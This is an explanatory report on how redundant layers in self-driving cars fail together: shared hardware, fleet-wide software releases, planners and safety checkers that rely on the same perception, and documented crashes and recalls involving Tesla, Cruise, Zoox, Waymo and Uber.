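In another respect, the problem is harder for cars. Ariane's inertial units detected their own error and reported it, but a neural network that misses a pedestrian usually reports no error, so nothing triggers the switch to the car's fallback. However, the car's two channels may receive slightly different images and miss the person at slightly different moments, which could allow one of them to brake. Both of Ariane's units measured the same motion and exceeded the same limit almost together.

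In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the Board advises that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data, but this advice doesn't transfer easily to cars. A rocket is much better off with an approximate orientation than with none, whereas a confident but wrong position may be worse for a car than an error message that makes it stop. The car's software would need an estimate of how uncertain the data are. The Board's advice to run no function in flight unless it is needed applies to cars without much change.

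### Separating the computers

Engineers have several ways to keep an error in one channel from reaching the other. Each works against certain errors and leaves others in place:

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processors with their own power supplies | A burnt-out chip or a power failure on one side | Bugs in software that both processors run |
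| Memory partitioning | One program overwriting another's data | Errors in the partitioning software, the chip or the program's own logic |
| Lockstep cores | A flipped bit in one core | A wrong algorithm or wrong input data |
| Different suppliers | A flaw in one supplier's chip or code | Errors in a shared specification, map or sensor |

Julitz and colleagues explain that designs with a single computer achieve higher reliability, but that designs with several are more robust against common causes of failure because designers have more scope to make the channels differ. In the designs they analyse, each microcontroller has its own watchdog, a device that monitors whether the microcontroller is working properly. A typical watchdog can restart a frozen program, but it can't detect a program that keeps sending wrong answers on time.

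Memory partitioning is a cheaper way to separate programs on the same computer. A program called a hypervisor gives each operating system its own part of the memory and blocks access to the rest. If the entertainment software crashes, it can't overwrite the list of detected pedestrians. But the programs may still compete for the same graphics processor, and every partition depends on the hypervisor.

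NVIDIA combines partitioning with more physical separation in IGX Thor, a version of its computer for robots. One hypervisor runs beneath the main operating systems. A "safety island", a small protected section for safety functions, and a separate microcontroller run their own operating systems. The safety island also has dedicated connections, power and clocks. It may therefore keep running if the hypervisor fails, though it can only act on the information it receives.

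Lockstep gives stronger protection against random hardware faults. *Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) describes how two processors execute the same code, either simultaneously or one or two clock ticks apart, while a circuit compares their results. If radiation flips a bit in one processor and changes a distance of 12 metres to 76, the other still has 12, and the circuit detects the difference.

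The short delay protects against some common causes. A disturbance in the clock or power supply can reach both cores at once and, if they are exactly in step, cause the same error in both. *SafeLS* (2023) describes a lockstep version of an open processor design that staggers the cores so that their electrical states always differ. The same disturbance should then cause different errors, which the circuit can detect.

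But lockstep can't detect an error in the program itself. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. For a car at 50 km/h, a program that always assumes a deceleration of 9 metres per second squared calculates about 11 metres. On a wet road where the car can only decelerate at 4 metres per second squared, the true distance is about 24 metres. Both cores calculate 11 metres, the circuit finds no difference, and the car brakes too late.

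Lockstep also prevents programs from using the second core for anything else. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, a 2023 paper, describes methods that instead run a task on two ordinary cores and keep them slightly out of step. The cores can do separate work when a task doesn't need a duplicate. But these methods don't protect the code that handles input and output, so an error there could still affect both copies.

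Using a different supplier can remove more of the shared design. NVIDIA's developer kit for cars, for example, pairs a Thor chip with a safety microcontroller from Renesas. A flaw in the Thor chip is unlikely to be in the microcontroller too. Both suppliers may still work from the same faulty requirements. A second supplier for Ariane 5 might have written the conversion differently, but the specification it received would still have omitted the rocket's trajectory and required the processor to shut down after an error.

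### One release across a fleet

Cars in a fleet also share software with each other. SiliconANGLE reported that Waymo operated about 4,000 vehicles in 11 American cities in August 2026. If they all run the same release, any defect in it is present in every vehicle.

A defect shared across a fleet can change the pattern of failures without changing their average number. If each of 4,000 cars independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, the fleet will average two breakdowns every five days. If a shared defect has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of stopping the whole fleet, the average is the same, but all 4,000 cars stop at once, about every 27 years on average. They could block roads across several cities and overwhelm remote support staff, as smaller fleet outages have already shown.

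Rare defects also show up sooner in a uniform fleet. If a defect appears once in 10 million kilometres and each car drives 300 kilometres a day, one car would take about 91 years on average to encounter it. A fleet of 4,000 would take about eight days. The developer can then repair every car with one update, a major advantage over human drivers, who don't automatically learn from one another's mistakes.

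A software update can be a common cause of failure. Developers can reduce this risk by sending it to a few cars first, which should reveal errors that appear often. This works less well for errors that appear only on a particular date or in a rare scene. Developers could also leave each car's fallback on the previous release for a while. A new bug would then affect only the main channel, but the fallback would keep any old bugs, and developers would have to test the two releases together.

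Sharing may soon extend across brands too. GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars* describes plans for a robotaxi fleet that will use NVIDIA's driving software in 28 cities on four continents by 2028. The ride-hailing companies Bolt, Grab and Lyft are also using Hyperion in their autonomous-driving projects. More customers will give NVIDIA more evidence about rare defects and more reason to fix them. But the same defect could then stop two competing robotaxi companies on the same day, so a city could not count on one to keep running when the other stops.

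## Why can a planner and its safety checker make the same mistake?

Even when a planner and its checker run on separate computers, with code from separate teams, the checker can approve a path that leads into an obstacle. The two layers often share a world model, so if perception misses the obstacle, neither will brake for it.

### How a checker works

The pattern is a form of the Simplex architecture, which the engineer Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. As *Synergistic Simplex* explains, it pairs a high-performing component that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. In a self-driving car, the layers repeat these steps many times a second:

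1. Perception software updates the world model.
2. The planner proposes a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
3. The checker predicts where other road users will be at each of those moments and tests the trajectory against its rules, such as keeping a safe distance and obeying traffic lights.
4. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it.
5. If it fails, a fallback supplies another trajectory, which may be an emergency stop.

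*Synergistic Simplex* adds a step before the fallback takes over. The safety layer sends the violated constraint back to the planner, which can then propose a better trajectory.

Checking a trajectory is much easier than choosing one. Finding a good path through city traffic may take a large neural network, while testing whether the car can stop in time takes a few lines of arithmetic. Engineers can therefore hope to verify the checker, but the verification covers only what the checker does with the information it receives.

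### A stalled van that is missing from the world model

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a van has broken down in its lane, 60 metres ahead. The perception network fails to detect the van, so the world model shows an empty lane. The planner proposes to continue at 50 km/h. The checker compares this trajectory with every object in the world model, finds no overlap and approves it.

If the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop. It will be that far from the van after about three seconds. At ten plans a second, the checker will have approved about 30 trajectories by then. If perception only detects the van at 15 metres, both layers will respond correctly, but the car will still hit it at about 29 km/h.

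A single missed detection is usually harmless, because tracking software keeps an object on record for a short time after the last detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. A detector that misses the car once is likely to miss it again, because consecutive images show the car from nearly the same angle. If the detector instead had an independent 10% chance of missing the car in each image, 14 misses in a row would be almost impossible.

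In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and altered the information passed from perception to control. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle each significantly increased the odds of a collision. A linear drift in perceived positions reduced the distance between vehicles but did not significantly increase the odds of a collision.

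A checker can still be very useful when it shares the planner's world model. Suppose perception misses one important obstacle in 10,000. When the world model is correct, the planner proposes a dangerous path in one encounter in 1,000, and the checker overlooks one in 1,000 of those. Without the checker, the car would follow a dangerous path about 11 times in 10,000 encounters. The checker cuts this to about 1.01 times, a reduction of more than 90%. But missed obstacles cause 99% of the remaining failures, so even a perfect checker using the same world model would prevent very few more.

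### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules that a checker can apply, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye. They started from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not assume that others will give you the right of way.
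- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about what others will do. The car can still be in an accident. For example, if it is surrounded by traffic on a motorway, it can't stop another driver from hitting it.

For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

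d = v_r t + ½ a t² + (v_r + a t)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's. The formula assumes a worst case in which the rear car accelerates at a during its response time t, then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking values of 6 for b_min and 8 for b_max. These values are for illustration. For a car at 50 km/h, the formula gives:

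| Situation | Distance required |
|---|---|
| Front car also travelling at 50 km/h | 14 m |
| The same, but the front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 16 m |
| Stationary vehicle ahead | 26 m |
| The same, but the response takes 1 second | 36 m |
| Stationary vehicle ahead, on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s² | 35 m |

If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

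The proof can fail if the values in the formula are wrong. If the checker assumes a dry road and the road is wet, it will let the car come within 26 metres of a stationary vehicle before responding. In the formula's worst case, the car then hits the vehicle at about 31 km/h. More cautious values reduce this risk but slow traffic. At the extreme, a checker that assumed the car in front could stop instantly would treat every moving car as stationary and require 26 metres where 14 would normally be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

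The formula also takes the distance and both speeds from perception. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) states that RSS can ensure safe operation if perception is free of errors. It gives a condition for a wrong approval: the perceived distance is greater than the RSS distance, but the real distance is smaller. If a van is 24 metres away and perception places it at 27, a checker that requires 26 metres will approve. An undetected van counts as infinitely far away, so the checker will approve however close the van is.

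*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) presents this dependence as an advantage, because RSS identifies which sensing failures matter. For example, failing to recognise an object 50 metres off the side of the road doesn't change what the car has to do. This narrows the problem, but the remaining failures mislead both the planner and the checker.

Oboril and colleagues estimated how rare such failures would have to be, using drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They found that about 20% of the time, cars were in a situation where failing to detect a vehicle ahead could cause a collision. To have no more than one severe collision in a million hours, a car could therefore have a severe perception miss only about once in 200,000 hours. This calculation assumes that perception misses and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain could make both more common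 at the same time, which would make the requirement stricter.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose reducing sensing errors with at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore moves the question of independence from planning back to perception. Mobileye's argument that two channels need fewer hours of testing also depends on this independence.

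### What SafetyNet's 95% measured

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early road test in San Francisco of a learned planner with a rule-based checker. The planner was a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving. A fallback layer checked whether each trajectory was physically possible, legal and unlikely to end in a collision. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated several alternatives, such as keeping a set speed or stopping, and chose the acceptable one closest to the original.

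They first tested the system in simulation:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here meant coming within 5 centimetres of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road. Passive driving meant falling behind the recorded car while travelling much more slowly than it had.

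The fallback layer had no perception of its own. The planner received a map and the positions and sizes of road users from the car's perception system. The fallback layer used the same map and checked the planner's trajectory against predictions of where the detected road users would go. A van missing from the perception output would have been missing from both layers' inputs.

The simulation couldn't reveal this weakness because Vitelli and colleagues built it from recorded perception output. If the software had missed a parked van during the original drive, the van wouldn't exist in the simulation, and the simulated car could drive through that spot without a collision. The 95% therefore measures how well the fallback layer caught the planner's mistakes when the world model was correct by definition, not how much the layer would reduce collisions on a road where perception sometimes fails.

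There is strong evidence that the fallback layer can correct planning mistakes. The planner sometimes treated a bus as if it were the size of a car, and the fallback layer corrected the resulting paths. With the fallback layer, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which drove much worse on their own.

The road test covered just over 150 miles with human safety drivers, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, fewer than one collision would be expected over that distance, so the test was too short to confirm the simulated result.

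### Shared predictions, maps and specifications

The planner and checker can also make the same mistake about an object that both have in their world model. In one simulated failure of SafetyNet, the car was driving close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback layer had no rule about how close the car could be to a lane boundary, and it didn't fully allow for uncertainty in its predictions. It failed to keep a comfortable distance from the oncoming vehicle.

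Checkers often use very simple predictions. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that assumes pedestrians will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. To allow for errors, it enlarges the box around each pedestrian by 50%. A box 0.5 metres wide grows to 0.75 metres, but someone who steps off the kerb can cover 1.5 metres in a second. If the planner makes the same assumption, both layers can accept a path just in front of that person. Poor prediction also contributed to Uber's fatal crash in 2018, in which the software detected a woman crossing the road but didn't predict her path correctly.

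Wang and colleagues tested the monitor with three end-to-end planners on 220 simulated routes. In one version, the monitor had to work out the surroundings from camera images. In the other, the simulator gave it the true positions of vehicles, signs and other objects. The average reductions were:

| Type of violation | With camera-based perception | With true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 51% | 57% |
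| Running stop signs and red lights | 51% | 100% |

The rule for stop signs and red lights worked perfectly with correct information, so perception errors explain the violations that remained in the camera version. Correct information reduced collisions only slightly, so many of the remaining ones must have had other causes, such as wrong predictions or a late takeover.

An outdated map can mislead both layers too. If it lacks a new stop sign, the planner will drive through and the checker will approve.

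A specification can leave out a situation altogether. Suppose separate teams write the planner and the safety checker from a specification that requires both programs to ignore lidar echoes from less than 20 centimetres above the road, because these usually come from the road surface or litter. Both programs will then ignore a steel beam lying across the lane. Both meet the specification, and tests based on it will pass because they don't include a beam.

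*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that, in simulated motorway driving, conventional safety monitors did not detect faulty high-level commands that were safe to carry out but made the journey impossible to complete. For example, a car could stay safely in its lane until it could no longer reach its exit. The monitors had no rule about reaching the destination, so giving them better sensors would not help.

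### Checkers with their own view of the road

The most direct way to protect against a van missing from the planner's obstacle data is to give the checker its own information about obstacles. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) lists avoiding common-cause failures between the main channel and its supervisor as a design principle.

Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Synergistic Simplex, has a safety layer with its own lidar obstacle detector. The detector uses a classical algorithm that groups nearby lidar points, with no neural network. It provably detects any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the detector would always detect an obstacle half a metre tall at 30 metres, so a car that needs 26 metres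 to stop could avoid it. The same reasoning gives a maximum safe speed.

This guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on training data, so the detector can find a kind of van that no network has learned to recognise. But it covers only whether an obstacle exists, and the safety layer's only response is to stop completely, which makes the car drive very cautiously. The proof also assumes that the lidar works as specified. Thick fog could break that assumption while also degrading the main channel's sensors.

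*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce unnecessary stops by letting the safety layer use lane positions from the main channel's neural networks. It allows this if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, which it defines as neither one feeding information to the other, directly or through other components. This is weaker than statistical independence because both functions can use the same camera, and low sun could hide the lane markings and an obstacle in the same image. If the safety layer then used the wrong lane position, it might treat the obstacle as outside the car's path even if its lidar had detected it.

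*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a simpler example, a small rover. Its learned controller uses cameras, while its monitor and backup controller use only lidar. The software reduces the lidar data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. Engineers can check such a system thoroughly, but a car in traffic needs much more information to know when to brake.

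Another option is to check the world model against raw sensor data. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes an earlier design that combined RSS with an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates whether each is occupied. If lidar echoes fill several cells in a lane that the world model shows as empty, the monitor can report an error without identifying the object as a van. The 2021 design instead uses sensor checks and plausibility checks to keep the monitor simple and lightweight. It detects errors but does not specify how the car should respond to them.

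Designers can also make the checker assume the worst when perception is uncertain. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS that accounts for perception uncertainty. If the van could be anywhere between 24 and 28 metres away, a cautious checker uses 24. This doesn't help when perception misses an object completely, because the checker then has no position to adjust.

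Caution also carries a risk, because a car that brakes unnecessarily can be hit from behind. Oboril and colleagues calculated that at 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of hard braking would lead to a severe collision only if the following car was less than 20 metres away. False alarms are therefore less dangerous than missed obstacles in motorway traffic, though drivers sometimes follow that closely.

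### Learned monitors

End-to-end planners make this problem more urgent because they may not produce a world model that a conventional checker can use. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for their safety still consists mainly of benchmark results, and predicts that practical systems will need monitors that run during driving. NVIDIA runs a conventional system, with its own perception, prediction and planning, alongside its end-to-end model. Safety software then selects either the end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

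Some researchers train the monitor itself. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, trained one on the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and compared it with RSS in simulated traffic. Both relied on Apollo's own perception. The researchers set the alarm thresholds to aim for false alarms in 5% of safe moments, then measured how many of the moments in the last three seconds before a collision each monitor flagged:

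| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 32% | 27% |
| Learned monitor | 47% | 76% |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that errors in perception and prediction may have contributed to RSS's poor results. Another possible reason is that traffic can look much the same before a dangerous cut-in as before a harmless one. The experiment doesn't contradict the RSS proof, which assumes correct inputs and covers only collisions that the car would cause. The learned monitor did better, but Cheng and colleagues trained and tested it on variations of the same two scenarios. The monitor also reads the same list of objects as the planner, so it could recognise a van missing from that list only through indirect signs.

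A monitor can also compare a planner's actions with its reasoning. Some driving models describe their intended manoeuvre in words before producing a trajectory, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the two match. This could catch a model that describes stopping and then drives on. But if the model doesn't detect a van on the road, its description and its trajectory will probably both be about an empty road, and the monitor will find them consistent.

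*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't use the list of objects. It draws the proposed trajectory on the front camera image and asks a vision-language model whether it is safe. The two models tested were poor monitors when used directly. One flagged 4.6% of the trajectories that would cause a collision, and the other flagged 39.1%.

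Marques and colleagues improved this by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activity and calibrating it on trajectories with known outcomes. They set the alarm threshold so that the monitor should miss at most 10% of the dangerous trajectories, giving more weight to scenes similar to the current one. In simulated scenarios not used for calibration, the monitors flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of dangerous trajectories. But they also raised false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of safe ones, so a car that braked at every alarm would hardly be usable.

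The 10% limit holds only if new scenes resemble those in the calibration data, which is least certain for rare obstacles. The monitor also relies on a single front camera. It could detect a van that the planner's software missed in a clear image, but not if glare hid the van from that camera.

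## What do crashes and recalls on public roads show?

Road incidents show how layers fail in real traffic, but few public records establish that two layers failed from a shared cause. In some of the best-known cases, one part made a mistake and no other part could correct it. In others, many cars with the same software made the same mistake.

Much of the evidence on driverless cars comes from recall reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These recalls usually involve a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo and Zoox left it blank in their 2026 reports on floodwater, freeway construction zones and smoke.

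| Case | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance in poor visibility | Perception and the system that should detect poor visibility failed in the same crashes |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | One part's error led the car to choose a harmful fallback |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | One car failed, for a reason Zoox has not published |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Two cars made the same wrong prediction |
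| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Many cars made the same mistake |
| Waymo, power cut, 2025 | Many cars needed the same remote staff at once |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Software failed, one backup was off and the human was distracted |
| Waymo, floodwater, 2026 | The car detected the hazard and drove on |

### Failures within one car

The clearest evidence of two layers failing together comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires a human to watch the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when poor visibility impairs the cameras.

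NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Investigators also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Glare is a plausible common cause of failure. It can hide a vehicle from the perception software, and in a car that relies on cameras, the degradation detection system, which should detect the glare, probably uses the same images. The human driver may be facing the same low sun and, without a warning, has less reason to take over. NHTSA has not published the detection system's inputs, so its use of the same images is an inference.

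These crashes can't show how strongly the layers' failures are correlated, because investigators started with cases in which every layer had already failed. If the cameras degraded but the warning came in time, there was probably no crash to report. Estimating how often the two layers fail together would also require a count of those cases.

The inquiry began in October 2024 with about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars and added six newer incidents. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine original crashes. NHTSA did not know which cars had received that update. It also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

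In July 2026, the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relayed a report by Electrek that NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 further requests, including one for records related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had until 12 August to answer. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, later identified more deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver assistance was reported as engaged, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

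In the Cruise case, an error in one part led the car to choose the wrong fallback. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Cruise later commissioned an investigation, in which the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was. One side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs until the car stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her after the impact.

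The record fits a cascading failure better than a common-mode one. The manoeuvre to the kerb worked as designed, but it was the wrong response to this collision. A separate check for a person under the car might have prevented the manoeuvre, provided the check did not rely on the same tracking software. The public account is not detailed enough to show whether the same bad data caused both the collision detector and the tracker to fail.

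Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, one with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that obscured an active fire scene. Nobody had placed cones across the road. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed. The case might look like a joint sensor failure, because smoke can degrade both cameras and lidar.

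In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall covered all 105 vehicles using the software. Zoox first strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fires, then released an update on 15 July. The company identified no injuries and no other such event.

Zoox investigated for more than two weeks but left the root-cause field blank. The sensors may have recorded too little information to detect the fire scene, or they may have recorded the smoke well enough but the software did not treat it as a reason to stop. A sensor that works through smoke would help more in the first case, and better training or a new driving rule would help more in the second. The late braking shows that some part of the system eventually responded, but not which part. The record therefore doesn't support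 calling this a common-mode failure.

Driverless vehicles from more than one company have had trouble at emergency scenes. Shepardson (2026), in *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, reported that NHTSA had warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The agency cited failures to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. This pattern fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some scenes are hard for any design, but it doesn't show how often two companies' systems would fail in the same scene.

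### Many cars making the same mistake

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

Waymo explained that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, because the pickup pointed in a different direction from the truck pulling it. The problem was therefore in prediction, and another sensor would probably not have helped. The second collision is good evidence of a common-mode failure across cars, because two cars with the same weakness made the same mistake when they met this unusual object.

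Waymo finished updating its cars on 12 January 2024 and later filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. In its account, Waymo did not say whether a checker had tested either car's path. If one did, it might have used the same wrong prediction, or had different information and still approved the path. The collisions therefore show that the two cars shared a weakness, but not whether the layers within each car shared one.

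The closed freeway lanes are a larger example:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One Waymo car drives past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five cars make the same kind of mistake in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
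| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo freeway driving takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The spring dates and the first vehicle count come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July. NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026) dates Waymo's original report to 12 June. The first recall covered fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway travel. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the larger count for the second recall, which also included the sixth generation.

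Twelve of the 13 spring entries into closed lanes occurred on two days. Cars with the same software met similar closures, and on each day several made the mistake. Within a fleet, such a closure has the same effect as a hard scene in the difficulty model. If one car enters a closed lane, the next car to arrive is much more likely to do so too.

It is harder to establish what happened inside each car. Waymo described the defect as inappropriately giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If the software recognised the zone but prioritised avoiding another hazard, a checker with a rule against entering closed lanes could have rejected the path. If it did not recognise the zone, a checker that used the same world model would have approved the path.

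Waymo has described a separate layer that validates trajectories, but the recall report does not mention that layer's decisions. The layer might have made the same error as the planner, lacked a suitable rule, or allowed the car to enter to avoid something else. The record is evidence of a repeated failure across the fleet, but it does not establish a common-mode failure of the planner and the validation layer.

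Waymo's June remedy made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered a construction zone. A list of planned closures is a useful second source because it doesn't depend on the car's sensors. But it omits unplanned closures, and it will be wrong if a road crew changes its schedule.

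Incidents resumed about three months after that remedy. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes days after the November update. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles also considered a Waymo car's apparent attempt to bypass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it was still working on a remedy when it announced the second recall. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

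A similar problem followed an earlier recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations it was investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. If a fleet-wide repair is incomplete, every car keeps the remaining defect.

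The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 overloaded a fallback that many Waymo cars shared. About 130,000 customers lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

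Remote staff are a much weaker fallback when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask once a day, at random times, and each request takes a worker two minutes. On average, one or two workers will be busy. But if a power cut makes 500 of those cars ask within the same ten minutes, the company will need about 100 workers to keep up. If it planned for independent requests, it will have far too few.

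The power cut was a common cause because it affected many cars through the same dark signals and left them waiting for the same staff. But the incident isn't evidence that the cars' sensors or computers failed, and most crossings apparently succeeded. Waymo responded with an update that gives cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also said it would revise the confirmation procedure, which dated from when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's account omitted how many cars stalled and how long each waited, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the delay came from the backlog.

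### One failure with no effective backup

In the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving test car, the car's sensors detected the victim in time, although the crash is often used as an example of failed perception. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, as an Uber test car approached at about 70 km/h. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. At that speed, she was about 110 metres away. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 24 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes responded.

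The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her previous movement and started a new prediction of her path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. About 1.2 seconds before the crash, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to reduce unnecessary braking. The car was still travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit her.

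Two other layers could have prevented the crash. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The other layer was the human operator, who was looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one.

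These layers failed for different reasons. The planning software failed because of its design, Uber had deliberately turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the operator was distracted. But the software's reliability may have affected the operator's attention, because a person who watches a system drive for hours without a serious mistake can become complacent. The NTSB criticised Uber for not guarding against this. A human supervisor is therefore not fully independent of the system, even though a person and a computer work very differently.

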